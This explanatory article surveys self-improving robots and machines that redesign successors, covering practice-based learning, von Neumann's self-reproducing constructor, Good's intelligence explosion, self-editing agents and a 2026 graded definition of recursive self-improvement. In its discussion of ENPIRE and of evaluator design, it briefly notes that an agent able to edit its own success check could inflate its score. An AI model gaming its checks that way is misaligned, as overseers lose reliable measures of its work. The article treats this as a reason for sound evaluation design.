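# Self-improving robots and machines that redesign their successors: what has been demonstrated and what remains speculative

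## What it means for a robot to improve itself or its successor

A self-improving robot is one that uses the results of its own attempts to get lastingly better at its work. More loosely, the term also covers machines that help design or build a successor, which is a new machine or version whose design draws on how its predecessor performed. There are working examples of several parts of this process. Robot arms improve with practice, AI models rewrite the code that trains robots, and design software proposes robot parts that people then make and test.

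Recursive self-improvement is a stronger idea, in which a system improves its own way of improving, so that later improvements are more effective. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines that design better machines. As of late 2026, nobody has shown recursive self-improvement in a robot. Zhou, Yang and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) and found no system that meets their definition, although many of the systems they graded improve themselves in some way. Much of the confusion in the subject comes from treating a robot that learns, a robot with a better gripper and a robot on an assembly line as successive steps towards the same thing.

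### What can change in a robot, and how

In a robot arm that pushes pins into holes, a learned program called the policy turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands many times a second. The harness is the code, stored skills, memory and prompts that surround the robot's learned models. It might include a routine that backs the arm off and tries again when a pin jams. The body includes the gripper and its fingertips. A factory, with its tools, suppliers, test benches and people, makes the body.

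Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The robot agent in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) could edit only the text that its frozen language model reads, which is about the smallest part of a harness that can be isolated. The edited versions still passed 18 to 42 more of 99 held-out test episodes than the starting version. The agent had mostly learned to manage with fewer requests to the language model, and little of what it learned concerned the robot's body.

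Every part changes through roughly the same loop. Someone or something proposes a change, builds it, tests it, learns from the result, and keeps or rejects it. The improvement procedure is whatever carries out these steps, and it nearly always includes people.

When the loop runs purely in software, a program can run its tests in seconds, and if the new version is worse, the old one can be restored intact. Luo and colleagues list the problems with running the same loop in the physical world: each candidate takes up robot time and causes wear, a person or machine has to reset the scene, and restoring old software does not repair a broken part. Checking whether an attempt worked also takes effort. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on real arms that push pins into 4 mm holes, and their automatic success check had to combine a camera view of the pin's alignment, the depth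 of insertion and an estimate of the contact force.

### How a robot learns to insert a pin

The simplest way to obtain a policy is imitation learning. A person repeatedly steers the arm through the task, and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded action in each recorded situation. But small errors compound, and if the pin drifts to a spot that no demonstration covered, the policy may not produce a sensible action. A common remedy is to have a person take over when the arm errs, then train the policy on those corrections too.

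In reinforcement learning, the arm tries actions and receives a reward, for example 1 for a seated pin and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely. This method works without demonstrations but needs a great many attempts and a reliable way to score each one.

A vision-language-action model is a policy built from a model first trained on images and text from the web. It usually takes in camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and puts out a short run of future movements (Kadam and Parsa, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Models*). Most recent ones have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and one well-known model, π0, trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data that people produced by remote control. Because one such model covers many tasks, teaching it to insert pins takes some extra training (fine-tuning) instead of a fresh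 start. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so the scores may overstate how well this works.

Because real attempts are slow, much of this training happens in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and touch. Modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, without damaging any hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that simulators gain this speed by simplifying the physics. Most assume perfectly rigid parts, reduce contact to a few points with a simple friction rule, and leave out wear. A policy can score very well in simulation by exploiting the resulting errors, then fail on the real machine.

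The reality gap is the difference between how a robot performs in simulation and in the physical world. (Aljalbout and colleagues reserve the term for the mismatch between the two environments, and call the resulting difference in scores the performance gap.) Pin insertion is especially prone to this gap because it depends on contact. In *Towards simulation-based optimization of compliant fingers for high-speed connector assembly*, Hartisch, Rother and colleagues (2025) loaded an electrical connector into a standard simulator. The software automatically simplified the connector's shape, which altered the fit between plug and socket, so they had to remodel it by hand. Xiao and colleagues saw the gap in a different task, pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. They used three coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code over many steps to reach a goal. All three solved the task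 in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

Evolutionary search can design robot bodies as well as control programs. *Evolving embodied intelligence from materials to machines* (Howard, Eiben and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard method. The search represents each design as a string of numbers, starts with a random population, and scores every member on the task with a "fitness function". It then mutates and recombines the strings to make a new generation, with high scorers more likely to be parents, and repeats until the results are good enough. Researchers long applied this mainly to controllers for fixed bodies, because bodies were hard to manufacture. The first 3D-printed evolved robot dates from 2000.

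### One arm, five cases

Suppose the arm lowers a pin and the tip lands on the rim of the hole. The force at the fingertips rises, the policy shifts the pin sideways, and the pin goes in. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on a real arm with hexagonal pegs and a clearance of 0.02 mm. They gave the arm hole positions that were wrong by up to 3 mm. A policy that could sense fingertip force succeeded in 38 of 45 trials, compared with 31 of 45 for one that could not, and it pressed less hard during insertion.

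That is good control, but the robot has not improved. All of its training took place beforehand in simulation, and it began the last trial with the same policy as the first. Zhou and colleagues exclude such gains for this reason. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for improvement by resetting everything that belongs to the current attempt and checking what remains.

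If the arm also records its attempts and trains on them overnight, it starts the next day with a better policy. This is learned adaptation, a lasting gain in what a robot can do that comes from an unchanging improvement procedure. The procedure need not change even over a thousand nights of such practice, and the robot may well stop improving. Luo and colleagues note that data from a robot's own attempts often bring modest gains that level off and can even reverse.

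The training recipe can change too, and people change it routinely. Ma and colleagues found that with a conventional reward, their simulated arm learned almost nothing about inserting a peg into one tight hexagonal hole unless training began with an easier version, apparently because the reward encouraged pushing down before the peg was lined up. They wrote a reward that gives more credit for downward progress as alignment improves, and success reached 98.2% without the easier stage. In the ENPIRE experiments, coding agents did this sort of work for pin insertion, reading logs and research papers and editing the training code. Their most valuable idea was an extra term that keeps the policy close to the demonstrated movements while it learns from reward, which added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average best success rate.

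A revised training method could be the start of recursion because it changes the improvement procedure itself, but it isn't recursion yet. The higher success rate might come from the extra practice that took place in the meantime. Ruling this out requires giving the old and new procedures the same start, experience and budget, then testing what each produces. If the new method does better, it is a better way to train arms. Under formal definitions, recursion depends on whether the agent that wrote the method has also become better at writing the next one, which is a separate question.

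Training can't change the stiffness of a robot's fingers, so at some point improving the robot means redesigning its gripper. Hartisch and colleagues studied springy 3D-printed fingers whose internal ribs can vary in density and angle. They simulated the insertion of two rectangular pegs and two common plugs (network and USB), then repeated the tests on a real robot, shifting the starting position by a tenth of a millimetre at a time until insertion failed. Well-chosen fingers widened the range of tolerable error by a factor of up to 2.29. The best finger depended on the part: the stiffest one tolerated the most error on some parts, but the reverse held on others. People ran this design loop, using the simulator as a tool.

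Co-design goes a step further by designing a robot's body and its control program together. *Structural Affinity* (2026) varied the shape of a robot hand's fingertips while training a single policy to work with all the shapes, in runs of about eight hours. The researchers then made the best fingertips and tried them on a real arm.

A robot that redesigns its own hardware can lose skills it has already learned. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) tested five trained vision-language-action models after replacing the simulated robot's gripper with various industrial ones. No model succeeded more than 30 times in 120 attempts with any new gripper, although every gripper could lift the test object under a scripted motion. For two of the models, appearance accounted for much of the drop. They succeeded 0 and 2 times in 100 when the gripper kept its old physics but looked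 like the new one. A gripper that makes insertion mechanically easier could therefore wipe out most of what the arm had learned, at least until it retrains.

In the final case, the arm inserts pins into the control boards of more arms like it. Companies report using robots to assemble robots, which is partial replication. The extent of replication depends on closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and assembly work that a self-copying system provides for itself. An arm that only inserts pins provides very little, since the motors, chips, metal, electricity and assembly plan all come from elsewhere. The new arm is also no better than the one that helped build it unless somebody has improved the design. Conversely, a workshop where people do all the assembly could produce a much better arm, designed with the help of its predecessor's records.

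### Four questions for every result

A full loop would connect these pieces. The arm's record of jammed pins would lead to a better gripper, machines would make and test it, and what the system gained from this redesign would help it do the next one better. Four questions help determine how much of this loop a given result demonstrates.

1. What changed? It may be the policy, the harness, the training method, the body or the factory, or only the course of a single attempt.

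2. Who or what changed it? "The robot improved itself" can describe a coding agent that rewrote the training code or an engineer who did so after watching the robot fail. Both are useful, but only the agent's rewrite takes the engineer out of that step.

3. Who built and tested the result? In ENPIRE, people supplied a few minutes of labelled successes and failures and assessed the tools for resetting the scene and checking the outcome. After that the tools were off limits to the agents. The restriction is a sound one, because an agent that can edit its own success check can raise its score without seating another pin. For a new gripper the question also takes in whoever ran the printer and bolted the fingers on.

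4. Did the next improvement become easier? For hardware the natural measure is the redesign cycle, the time from the start of one machine generation's design to the start of the next, with building, testing and tooling included. For software it may be robot hours or computing cost. This is the question that results most rarely answer. Xiao and colleagues come near it: when their agents had finished with pins, they wrote up what had worked, and agents that received these notes went on to reach a high success rate at seating graphics cards in a motherboard. Perhaps the notes helped a great deal. To know how much, one would set the same agents the same task, with the same budget and no notes.

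## Theory: what self-reproduction and recursive self-improvement require

Before a machine can make the next improvement easier, it must be able to help produce a machine better than itself. In the 1940s it was not obvious that any machine could. Living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complicated. Machines, however, seemed limited to making things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, and a machine that builds another would seem to need a full plan of it as well as the equipment to carry out the plan.

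In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann, in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, showed how a machine could copy itself. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was also looking for a threshold of complexity beyond which machines reproduce without outside control and possibly become more complex.

### Von Neumann's constructor

Von Neumann imagined a reservoir in which simple parts float in large numbers. About a dozen kinds are enough. An early list of his has eight: four that handle signals, a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when it receives a signal, a part that welds and a part that cuts. Some of these parts can form a chain that works like a punched tape and encodes instructions for building a machine. This chain is the description. The machine that uses it has three sections:

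- The constructor, A, reads a description, gathers the necessary parts and builds the machine.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.

Someone writes a description of the constructor, copier and controller and inserts it into the machine. The controller starts the constructor, which builds a second machine with an empty slot for a description. Then the controller starts the copier, which duplicates the description and puts the duplicate into the slot. Finally, the controller separates the new machine from the original. The new machine is identical to the original, so it can reproduce in the same way.

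The machine must both execute its description as instructions and copy it as data. If it only executed the description, the offspring would have no description of its own and could build nothing, so the line would end after one generation. If it only copied the description, it would produce more tapes but no new machine. Nor can the description include itself among the things to build, because it would then have to contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann later worked out the sizes for a version that runs on a grid of cells. A machine filling a rectangle of 1,000 cells needs a description at least 2,012 cells long, which cannot fit inside the machine. The copier removes the problem because it can duplicate a tape of any length without interpreting it.

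In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp give two reasons why von Neumann avoided having the copier inspect the machine directly. A working machine can change during the inspection, and a solid object usually has to be taken apart before its inside is visible. A static, linear chain avoids both problems. Software does too, so a program can reproduce by copying itself directly from memory.

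Von Neumann then added an extra piece of machinery, F, to the description, so that the machine builds an F each time it reproduces. If a random change makes that part of the description specify F′ instead, the constructor builds F′ and the copier duplicates the altered description, so every later generation builds F′ too. A change to a finished F is not inherited, because the constructor and copier use only the description. Similarly, if a technician files down a robot gripper's fingertip and the pins stop jamming, that arm has improved, but the next arm built will still jam until somebody changes the drawing.

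Changes to the description of A, B or C are much riskier, because they can damage the ability to reproduce. Von Neumann expected them to leave the offspring sterile. McMullin and colleagues disagree, and tested this in Tierra, a system in which small programs reproduce and mutate in a computer's memory. Their starting program decoded its genome using a lookup table, which the genome also encoded. Some descendants had a different table and still produced offspring like themselves. As a check, the researchers put one descendant's genome into the original program, which could not rebuild the descendant from it. The result shows that offspring can still reproduce after a change in how they decode their own description, although the researchers did not expect such slight changes to affect the course of evolution much.

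This dispute matters for recursion because F is the machine's useful product, while A, B and C are its means of making successors. If only F can change, the machine might improve at its work indefinitely without getting better at making successors. A robot that practises under a fixed training procedure is in roughly this position.

### What the argument about complexity proves

Von Neumann proved that a machine can in principle build another as complicated as itself and, given a longer description, can build additional things as well. Successive generations of machines therefore do not have to become simpler, though he thought they probably do below some minimum level of complication. In 1949 he guessed that this threshold was in the millions of simple parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

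Von Neumann left the detailed grid design unfinished. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, described an implementation decades later. That machine has 6,329 cells, plus a description that takes up 145,315 more, and it needs about 63 billion steps to make one copy. A cell on a grid isn't comparable to a girder or a muscle, so these numbers don't settle whether the guess was right. Copying alone takes far less machinery, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls universal construction "absurdly overkill" if self-replication is the only aim. *From Idea to Reality* explains that von Neumann wanted the generality so that machines could do useful tasks as well as reproduce, with the tasks becoming more complex as the machines evolved.

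The proof does not show that successors will be better. Most random changes to a description are harmful, and the machine does not test its offspring or select the good ones. Von Neumann knew that a serious theory of evolving machines would first need a definition of "efficiency", but he never supplied one. He did remark that a designer could add devices that rewrite the description in response to the machine's experience, which would make it a machine that redesigns its successor. He thought this was a step in the right direction but needed much more analysis.

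Von Neumann made generous assumptions about the constructor's surroundings. Finished parts float by in unlimited numbers, and the constructor can recognise each one by touch. Energy is freely available, although he considered adding a battery later. The early version ignores force, and the grid version assumes that no other active machine gets in the way. He conceded that taking the parts as given threw away half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. For physical machines, that half is closure, meaning whether a machine can make all of its own parts, such as its motors, and the logic of the constructor does not cover it.

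### Good's argument, and programs that edit themselves

Von Neumann's machine will build from any description, good or bad. The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered where better designs would come from. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

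Good's argument defines the machine as a better designer than people, but it also requires the machine to design something better than itself. The unstated step is presumably that, since people designed this machine, a better designer with similar resources should be able to design a better one. The same step must then hold for the second machine and the third. Good's premises do not fix how large each step is or how long it takes. If each generation is a slightly better designer, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster than design ability, progress will slow down rather than explode.

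The other gap is physical, because designing is an intellectual activity but finding out whether a gripper works involves making one and using it. Good's definition requires a machine to have superior judgement, but not to be able to build or test what it designs. Von Neumann's constructor can build whatever a description specifies, but it cannot judge what to build.

Software has come closest to Good's loop so far. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which Zhou and colleagues cite as a formal precedent, is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites. It makes a rewrite only after proving, from axioms about its code and its surroundings, that the change will serve its goals better than continuing to search. This standard is very demanding. For a robot, the axioms would have to cover friction, wear and whatever else it might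 encounter.

Later systems replaced proof with testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of progressively better agents so that later agents can build on successful variants. It can improve recursively only to the extent that agents better at coding tasks are also better at modifying themselves. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes that dependence by combining a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which writes the modifications, in a single editable program. Because the meta agent is itself editable, the system can rewrite how it generates future modifications. In von Neumann's terms, changes can reach the constructor as well as F.

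A system that can edit its own improvement method does not necessarily get better by doing so. Zhou and colleagues note that *Hyperagents* includes comparisons with a fixed improver, which is the right kind of control, and that another self-editing system, VERSE, did not gain in every setting from changing its method. In the position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025), Liu and van der Schaar argue that existing self-improving agents rely mostly on fixed loops that people designed. In their view, an agent needs to assess its own abilities, plan what and how to learn, and use the results to learn better next time.

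### A definition for robots

In October 2026 Zhou and colleagues proposed a formal definition of recursive self-improvement for physical machines. They write the state of a robot after k rounds of improvement, which they call a generation, as

Sₖ = (Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ, Dₖ)

Θ stands for the weights of the learned models the robot uses while working, such as its policy. H is the harness. Φ is the improvement procedure. Its Adapt stage changes the harness, its Train stage changes the weights, and its Ver (verification) stage selects which changes to keep. D is the store of experience, including records of earlier attempts at improvement.

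Zhou and colleagues sort components by use. Anything the robot uses during a task belongs to Θ or H, while anything that only produces or judges improvements belongs to Φ. A success detector that runs only during training is therefore part of Φ. Retraining that detector every night does not count as changing Φ, as long as the recipe stays the same.

In each round the robot works, and its new records turn Dₖ into Dₖ₊₁. The procedure then produces the next generation:

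(Θₖ₊₁, Hₖ₊₁, Φₖ₊₁) = Φₖ(Θₖ, Hₖ, Φₖ; Dₖ₊₁)

Φₖ appears twice on the right because it is both the procedure being applied, outside the brackets, and one of the things that procedure can change, inside them. The pin-inserting arm might record a day of jams, fine-tune its policy on the successes, and add a routine for backing off. These steps change Θ and H. If the arm also switches from imitation to reinforcement learning because imitation has stopped helping, and keeps the switch for later rounds, it has changed Φ.

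A system that can edit Ver can lower its own standards. Zhou and colleagues therefore place an evaluator, E, outside the system, with a set of tasks and a scoring rule, Q, that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or alter. E scores the working robot, and the score J(Θ, H) measures the procedure only indirectly, through the robots it produces. E also judges changes to Ver. When someone adds tasks to E, older generations must be tested on them too, or the comparison must use a fixed subset of tasks.

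On this basis they define two things. *Physical self-improvement* has three conditions:

1. The procedure itself makes at least one lasting change to Θ or H, and no person writes into Θ, H or Φ during the period in question.
2. The changes behind the gain depend on what happened when the robot acted, either in the real world or in a physics simulator. Predictions from a learned model of the world are not enough on their own.
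3. The final generation scores higher on E than the initial one.

*Physical recursive self-improvement* keeps the requirement of physical grounding and strengthens the other two conditions. The procedure must also be able to change its own stages, and later rounds must inherit and use those changes. Each updated procedure must also outperform its predecessor in a matched comparison. Given the same starting generation, experience and budget, Φₖ must produce a higher-scoring robot than Φₖ₋₁ does, with the gain measured across tasks.

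People may design everything about the initial generation. The ban on human edits applies only from the moment at which the claimed improvement begins.

Zhou and colleagues then grade systems on six levels.

| Level | What the system changes by itself | Where the gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing lasting, or only with people correcting or labelling along the way | Not applicable |
| L1 | Models or harness | The same task |
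| L2 | The improvement procedure as well | The same task |
| L3 | Models or harness | Other tasks |
| L4 | The improvement procedure as well | Other tasks |
| L5 | As L4, and each new procedure beats the last in a matched comparison | Other tasks |

L1 to L4 are the four combinations of answers to two yes-or-no questions. Despite the numbering, a system at L3 has not done everything that a system at L2 has.

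"Other tasks" also has a technical meaning. Zhou and colleagues identify a task by the sequence of skills it requires, so getting a cup from a table and getting one from the top of a cabinet are the same task, while getting one from behind a closed cabinet door is a different task. They applied this rule to the tests of seven well-known systems and found that five did not show improvement across tasks. Eureka, for instance, writes reward code for 29 tasks, but it optimises a separate reward for each and tests the resulting policy on that same task. ASPIRE and LRLL passed because their tests combined familiar skills into new sequences.

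None of the systems in the survey reached L5. Few of the works that Zhou and colleagues reviewed change the improvement procedure, and fewer show that changing it makes later improvement more effective. They found no benchmark that tests for all of this in robots. Existing benchmarks measure how well robots perform tasks, or measure recursive improvement mainly in digital settings.

### Telling recursion from practice

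An example shows what the matched comparison adds. All the numbers in it are invented.

An arm seats 40% of its pins at first, 60% after a night of practice, and 70% after a second night. This is learned adaptation rather than recursion because the training recipe was the same on both nights. That would be true even if the second night had brought a larger gain than the first, since an arm that succeeds more often also collects more successful examples to learn from.

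Now suppose that the system revises its recipe. A clear way to test the revision is to go back to the saved 40% version and train it twice, once with each recipe, using the same records and the same amount of robot time. If the arm reaches 60% with the old recipe and 68% with the revised one, the extra 8 points are evidence that the revised recipe is better. We would learn much less by applying the revised recipe to the arm that already seats 60%. If that arm reached 73%, most of the gain would have come anyway, because the old recipe took the same arm to 70%.

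They may be weak evidence, however. With 50 test insertions for each version, 60% and 68% are 30 and 34 successes. The standard error of the difference is nearly 10 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. With 500 insertions each, the standard error falls to about 3 points, and the gap becomes fairly convincing. Training is also partly random, so each recipe should have several training runs.

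Even a convincing gap is only one step. Whoever wrote the revision may have had one good idea and no more. The next question is whether the revised procedure can itself produce a further revision that is better still. Hence the need for repeated rounds. Suppose that this happens three times, and that every procedure gets the same 40% arm, the same records and the same budget:

| Procedure | Success after training | Gain over the 40% start | Gain over the previous procedure |
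|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20 points | – |
| First revision | 68% | 28 points | 8 points |
| Second revision | 72% | 32 points | 4 points |
| Third revision | 74% | 34 points | 2 points |

Each procedure works better than the one before. If the result also held across tasks, and the system had made the revisions itself from physical experience, the system would meet the definition. But each revision helps half as much as the last, and if that pattern continued, the success rate would approach 76% but never exceed it. So a system can be recursive without anything like Good's explosion, which would require that the gains not shrink from round to round, or that the rounds get faster.

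In their introduction, Zhou and colleagues describe L5 as requiring each update to yield "a larger gain than the previous one". Their formal definition requires only that each new procedure beat its predecessor. In the table's example, the gain over a common starting point rises from 20 points to 34, while the gain over the previous procedure shrinks, so the two descriptions match only if "gain" means the gain over the common starting point.

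The revised procedure must be tested on new tasks because a revision can help the arm insert pins and be useless for anything else. It might contain a reward tuned to one hole, or a camera threshold that suits one bench. A system that writes such revisions may have learned nothing about how to improve beyond that task. The evidence that it has is much stronger if the revised procedure also beats the old one at teaching the arm to open a drawer and take out a part.

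Testing four procedures, with five training runs each, on three tasks at 500 trials per task requires 30,000 trials. At half a minute each, that is 250 hours of robot time, or about ten days without a break, which a well-equipped laboratory could manage. For a task that takes ten minutes, it is 5,000 hours. Neither figure includes training. The amount of testing required may partly explain why nobody has demonstrated L5, in which case the survey's finding partly reflects missing tests. A system could in principle already be improving recursively without anyone having run the comparison that would show it.

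### Where the definition is open to dispute

This is one group's proposal, only a few months old, and other researchers draw the boundaries differently. Zhou and colleagues cite one survey that treats transfer to new tasks as a separate question from recursion, and another that warns against combining independent dimensions into a single scale. If recursion doesn't require transfer, a system that kept getting better at improving on one family of tasks might count as recursive, though it would stay at L2 in Zhou and colleagues' scheme.

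Placing a system on the scale also takes judgement. Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the test courses for Eurekaverse, which trains robots on generated parkour courses, required new sequences of skills, so they did not count its results as improvement across tasks. A system's placement depends heavily on how finely one divides skills. Seating a pin and plugging in a USB connector would probably count as the same task because both are "grasp, then insert", although an engineer who had to automate both might consider them different tasks. A robot that learns quickly from human corrections can be useful but is still at L0 by definition, because the higher levels count only autonomous improvement.

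"Physical" here includes interaction in a physics simulator, which is enough to satisfy the grounding condition. A system could therefore, in principle, reach L5 without moving a real arm. Zhou and colleagues do say that simulation alone cannot establish that hardware is safe. Given the reality gap, it also seems reasonable to ask for a real robot in the final comparison.

For machines that redesign their successors, the most important limit of this definition is that S covers weights, harness, procedure and experience but has no term for the body. If the arm's records led to a better gripper, Θ would include the policy that learned to use it, but S would omit the gripper itself. One could add a term for the body, and von Neumann's argument suggests that it should contain the drawings and assembly instructions, since a successor inherits these. The improvement procedure would then need further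 stages for designing and making parts.

The matched comparison would also apply to redesign. The old and new design procedures would each get the same drawings, record of jams and budget, including workshop time, and the evaluator would score the resulting grippers. Restoring the starting point would require building a new gripper, because a worn one no longer matches the drawing. Each round would last a full redesign cycle, which for most machines is much longer than a night of practice.

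## Experiments in which robots improve with practice

Letting a robot practice overnight takes relatively few resources, and most of the evidence for self-improving robots comes from experiments of this kind. People design the improvement procedure in advance and do not change it while the robot learns.

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes an early example, a four-legged robot that had to discover the shape of its own body. The robot moved its joints, recorded how its body tilted, and kept several candidate models of itself that fitted the records. For its next test, it chose the movement for which the models' predictions differed most. It then used the best model to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found a different gait.

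In 2023 Google DeepMind's RoboCat used a robot's own attempts to train a large policy for many tasks. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025), the policy first imitated demonstrations. RoboCat's developers then ran it, relabelled each attempt with the goal it had reached, and added the attempts to the training data. If a robot told to push a block to the centre pushes it into the left corner instead, the attempt still shows how to push a block into that corner. Ghasemipour and colleagues caution that relabelling does not always produce a better policy.

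In other work from those years, researchers tried to reduce the human effort each attempt required. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes MEDAL++ (2023), in which a robot learned both to do a task and to undo it, so it could mostly reset the scene itself. In AutoRT (2024), pretrained models proposed tasks for a fleet of robots.

### The practice loop

For the pin-inserting arm, one round of practice might go like this:

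1. The arm attempts the insertion a few hundred times and stores what its cameras saw and how it moved.
2. A person, a sensor or a trained model decides which attempts succeeded.
3. The procedure selects the experience to learn from, which may be only the successes.
4. Training adjusts the policy.
5. The new policy and the old one try the same fresh set of pin positions.
6. The better policy goes on to the next round.

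Some procedures omit the last two steps, which can let performance decline. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, started simulated robots with a training program that tended to make the policy worse. One version of the loop kept a new policy only if it did at least as well as its parent over 200 test episodes, while another accepted every update. After six rounds, the version with the test was ahead by 8.4 to 15.5 percentage points on average. In one example without the test, success fell from 58.5% to 7%.

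The third and fourth steps depend on what counts as a good example. The simplest method is success filtering, which keeps the successful attempts and trains the policy to imitate them. This is stable and easy to run, but it discards all the information in the failed attempts. The policy also learns to copy any fumbling in the successful ones.

A learned value estimate can judge individual movements. In RECAP, a method that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, every time step costs one point and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. A second model learns to predict the total from any situation o. For an attempt that is going well, this value V(o) is roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action then compares what happened over the next N steps with what the model expected:

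A = (reward over the N steps) + V(situation afterwards) − V(situation before)

Suppose the model predicts 300 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 200. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = 50, so the arm is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the arm had dropped the pin and the model then predicted 350 more steps, the advantage would be −100. RECAP labels an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then trains the policy on all the actions with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the policy always receives the "positive" label, which makes it favour the better kind of action.

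Ghasemipour and colleagues use a similar estimate, from a model that learns from demonstrations to predict how many steps remain before the robot reaches its goal. During practice, each action earns a reward equal to the drop in the predicted number, and an attempt counts as a success when that number is close to zero.

The third kind of signal is human corrections, in which an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake. RECAP labels all corrections as positive. Amin and colleagues find that corrections help remove large mistakes, but they note that taking over disrupts the attempt and that even experts can't easily teach subtler qualities such as speed.

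### What practice added

Practice can improve a robot more than further demonstrations can. Ghasemipour and colleagues trained two policies for robot arms that push coloured blocks around a table, one on 20% of an existing set of demonstrations and the other on 80%. Both succeeded about 62–63% of the time, so four times as much human data made almost no difference. After three or four robot stations practised for about 20 hours, both policies' success rates rose to 87–88%, although practice added only about 3% to the number of episodes.

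The researchers then replaced the blocks with a plastic banana, which neither the policy nor the reward model had seen in this task. A banana spins if the arm pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two stations, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the arm had learned to push from the middle or the tips. Block pushing suits unattended practice because the next attempt can usually start from wherever a failed push leaves the blocks. The same method also improved peg insertion in simulation, but the camera images did not show whether the peg had reached the bottom of the socket, so the researchers had to add a reward from the simulator's success signal.

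RECAP tested practice on longer and messier tasks. Two-armed robots folded laundry, made espresso with a commercial machine and assembled cardboard boxes for a factory. The main baseline was the same model trained on demonstrations of the task. Practice more than doubled successes per hour on espresso and on a varied mix of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without corrections, and output per hour rose by 50%. Box assembly needed more data. Its output fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

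Amin and colleagues also gave the same practice data to two established learning methods. Neither came close to RECAP's output per hour, so the learning method evidently matters as well as the practice. Unlike Ghasemipour and colleagues, they did not compare practice with an equal amount of extra demonstration.

Real attempts are slow, so a robot can instead practise in a learned world model, here a video generator that predicts what the cameras would show after each movement. Such models learn mostly from successful demonstrations, so they predict success too often. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a world model trained on demonstrations to replay 20 real failures involving contact. The model wrongly predicted success in 11 of them, but in only one after it had also trained on the robot's own attempts.

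Guo and colleagues then ran two rounds on a real arm with five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. Each round used 50 real attempts per kind of task and 500 imagined ones. The baseline, success filtering, had the same number of real attempts but no imagined ones.

| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success filtering | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |
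| VLAW | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |

The abstract gives the total gain as 39.2 points, but the detailed results imply 40.8. Each figure comes from 250 test trials, which makes the final gap of 11.6 points more than three standard errors, so luck in the trials is unlikely to explain it. VLAW did about as well after one round as filtering did after two, which suggests that imagination replaced roughly one round of real practice.

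In all three experiments, the robots learned from situations they could reach by themselves or with an operator's help. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated kitchen robots that had the individual skills for a long task but stalled partway through it. A vision-language model that the researchers did not train monitored the scene and chose the next instruction, such as turning on the stove, from a short list, while the robot's policy produced every movement. The researchers kept the successful attempts, replaced the step-by-step instructions with the original request, and trained the policy on these attempts so that it no longer needed the vision-language model.

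After coached practice, the policy's unaided success rate across 18 simulated tasks rose from 47.4% to 59.3%. Training on the same amount of extra human demonstration raised it to 49.4%, and training on the policy's own uncoached successes raised it to 51.9%. The coach used for the 59.3% result read a text description of the simulator's state, which a real robot would not have. With a coach that saw only camera images, the success rate reached 56.8%. Including a second training run reduced the average lead over uncoached practice somewhat, to 5.5 points.

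Tao and colleagues conclude that the policies lacked only an instruction for the next step. That seems too strong, because most stalled robots remained stalled even when told what to do. The right instruction multiplied the chance of finishing the next part of a stalled task by 4.6, but only from about 3% to about 13%, a gain of 10.5 percentage points.

The four experiments differ most in how much work they left to people:

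| | Corrections | Resets | Judging success | Other human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghasemipour and colleagues, real block pushing | None | One person for all stations | None during practice | A large set of demonstrations |
| Amin and colleagues | None for T-shirts and shorts; in 360 of 960 box attempts per round | People | People | Demonstrations of each task |
| Guo and colleagues | None | People | People for real attempts, a model for imagined ones | 25 demonstrations per kind of task |
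| Tao and colleagues | None | Simulator | Simulator | Lists of next steps; 80% of training samples were human demonstrations |

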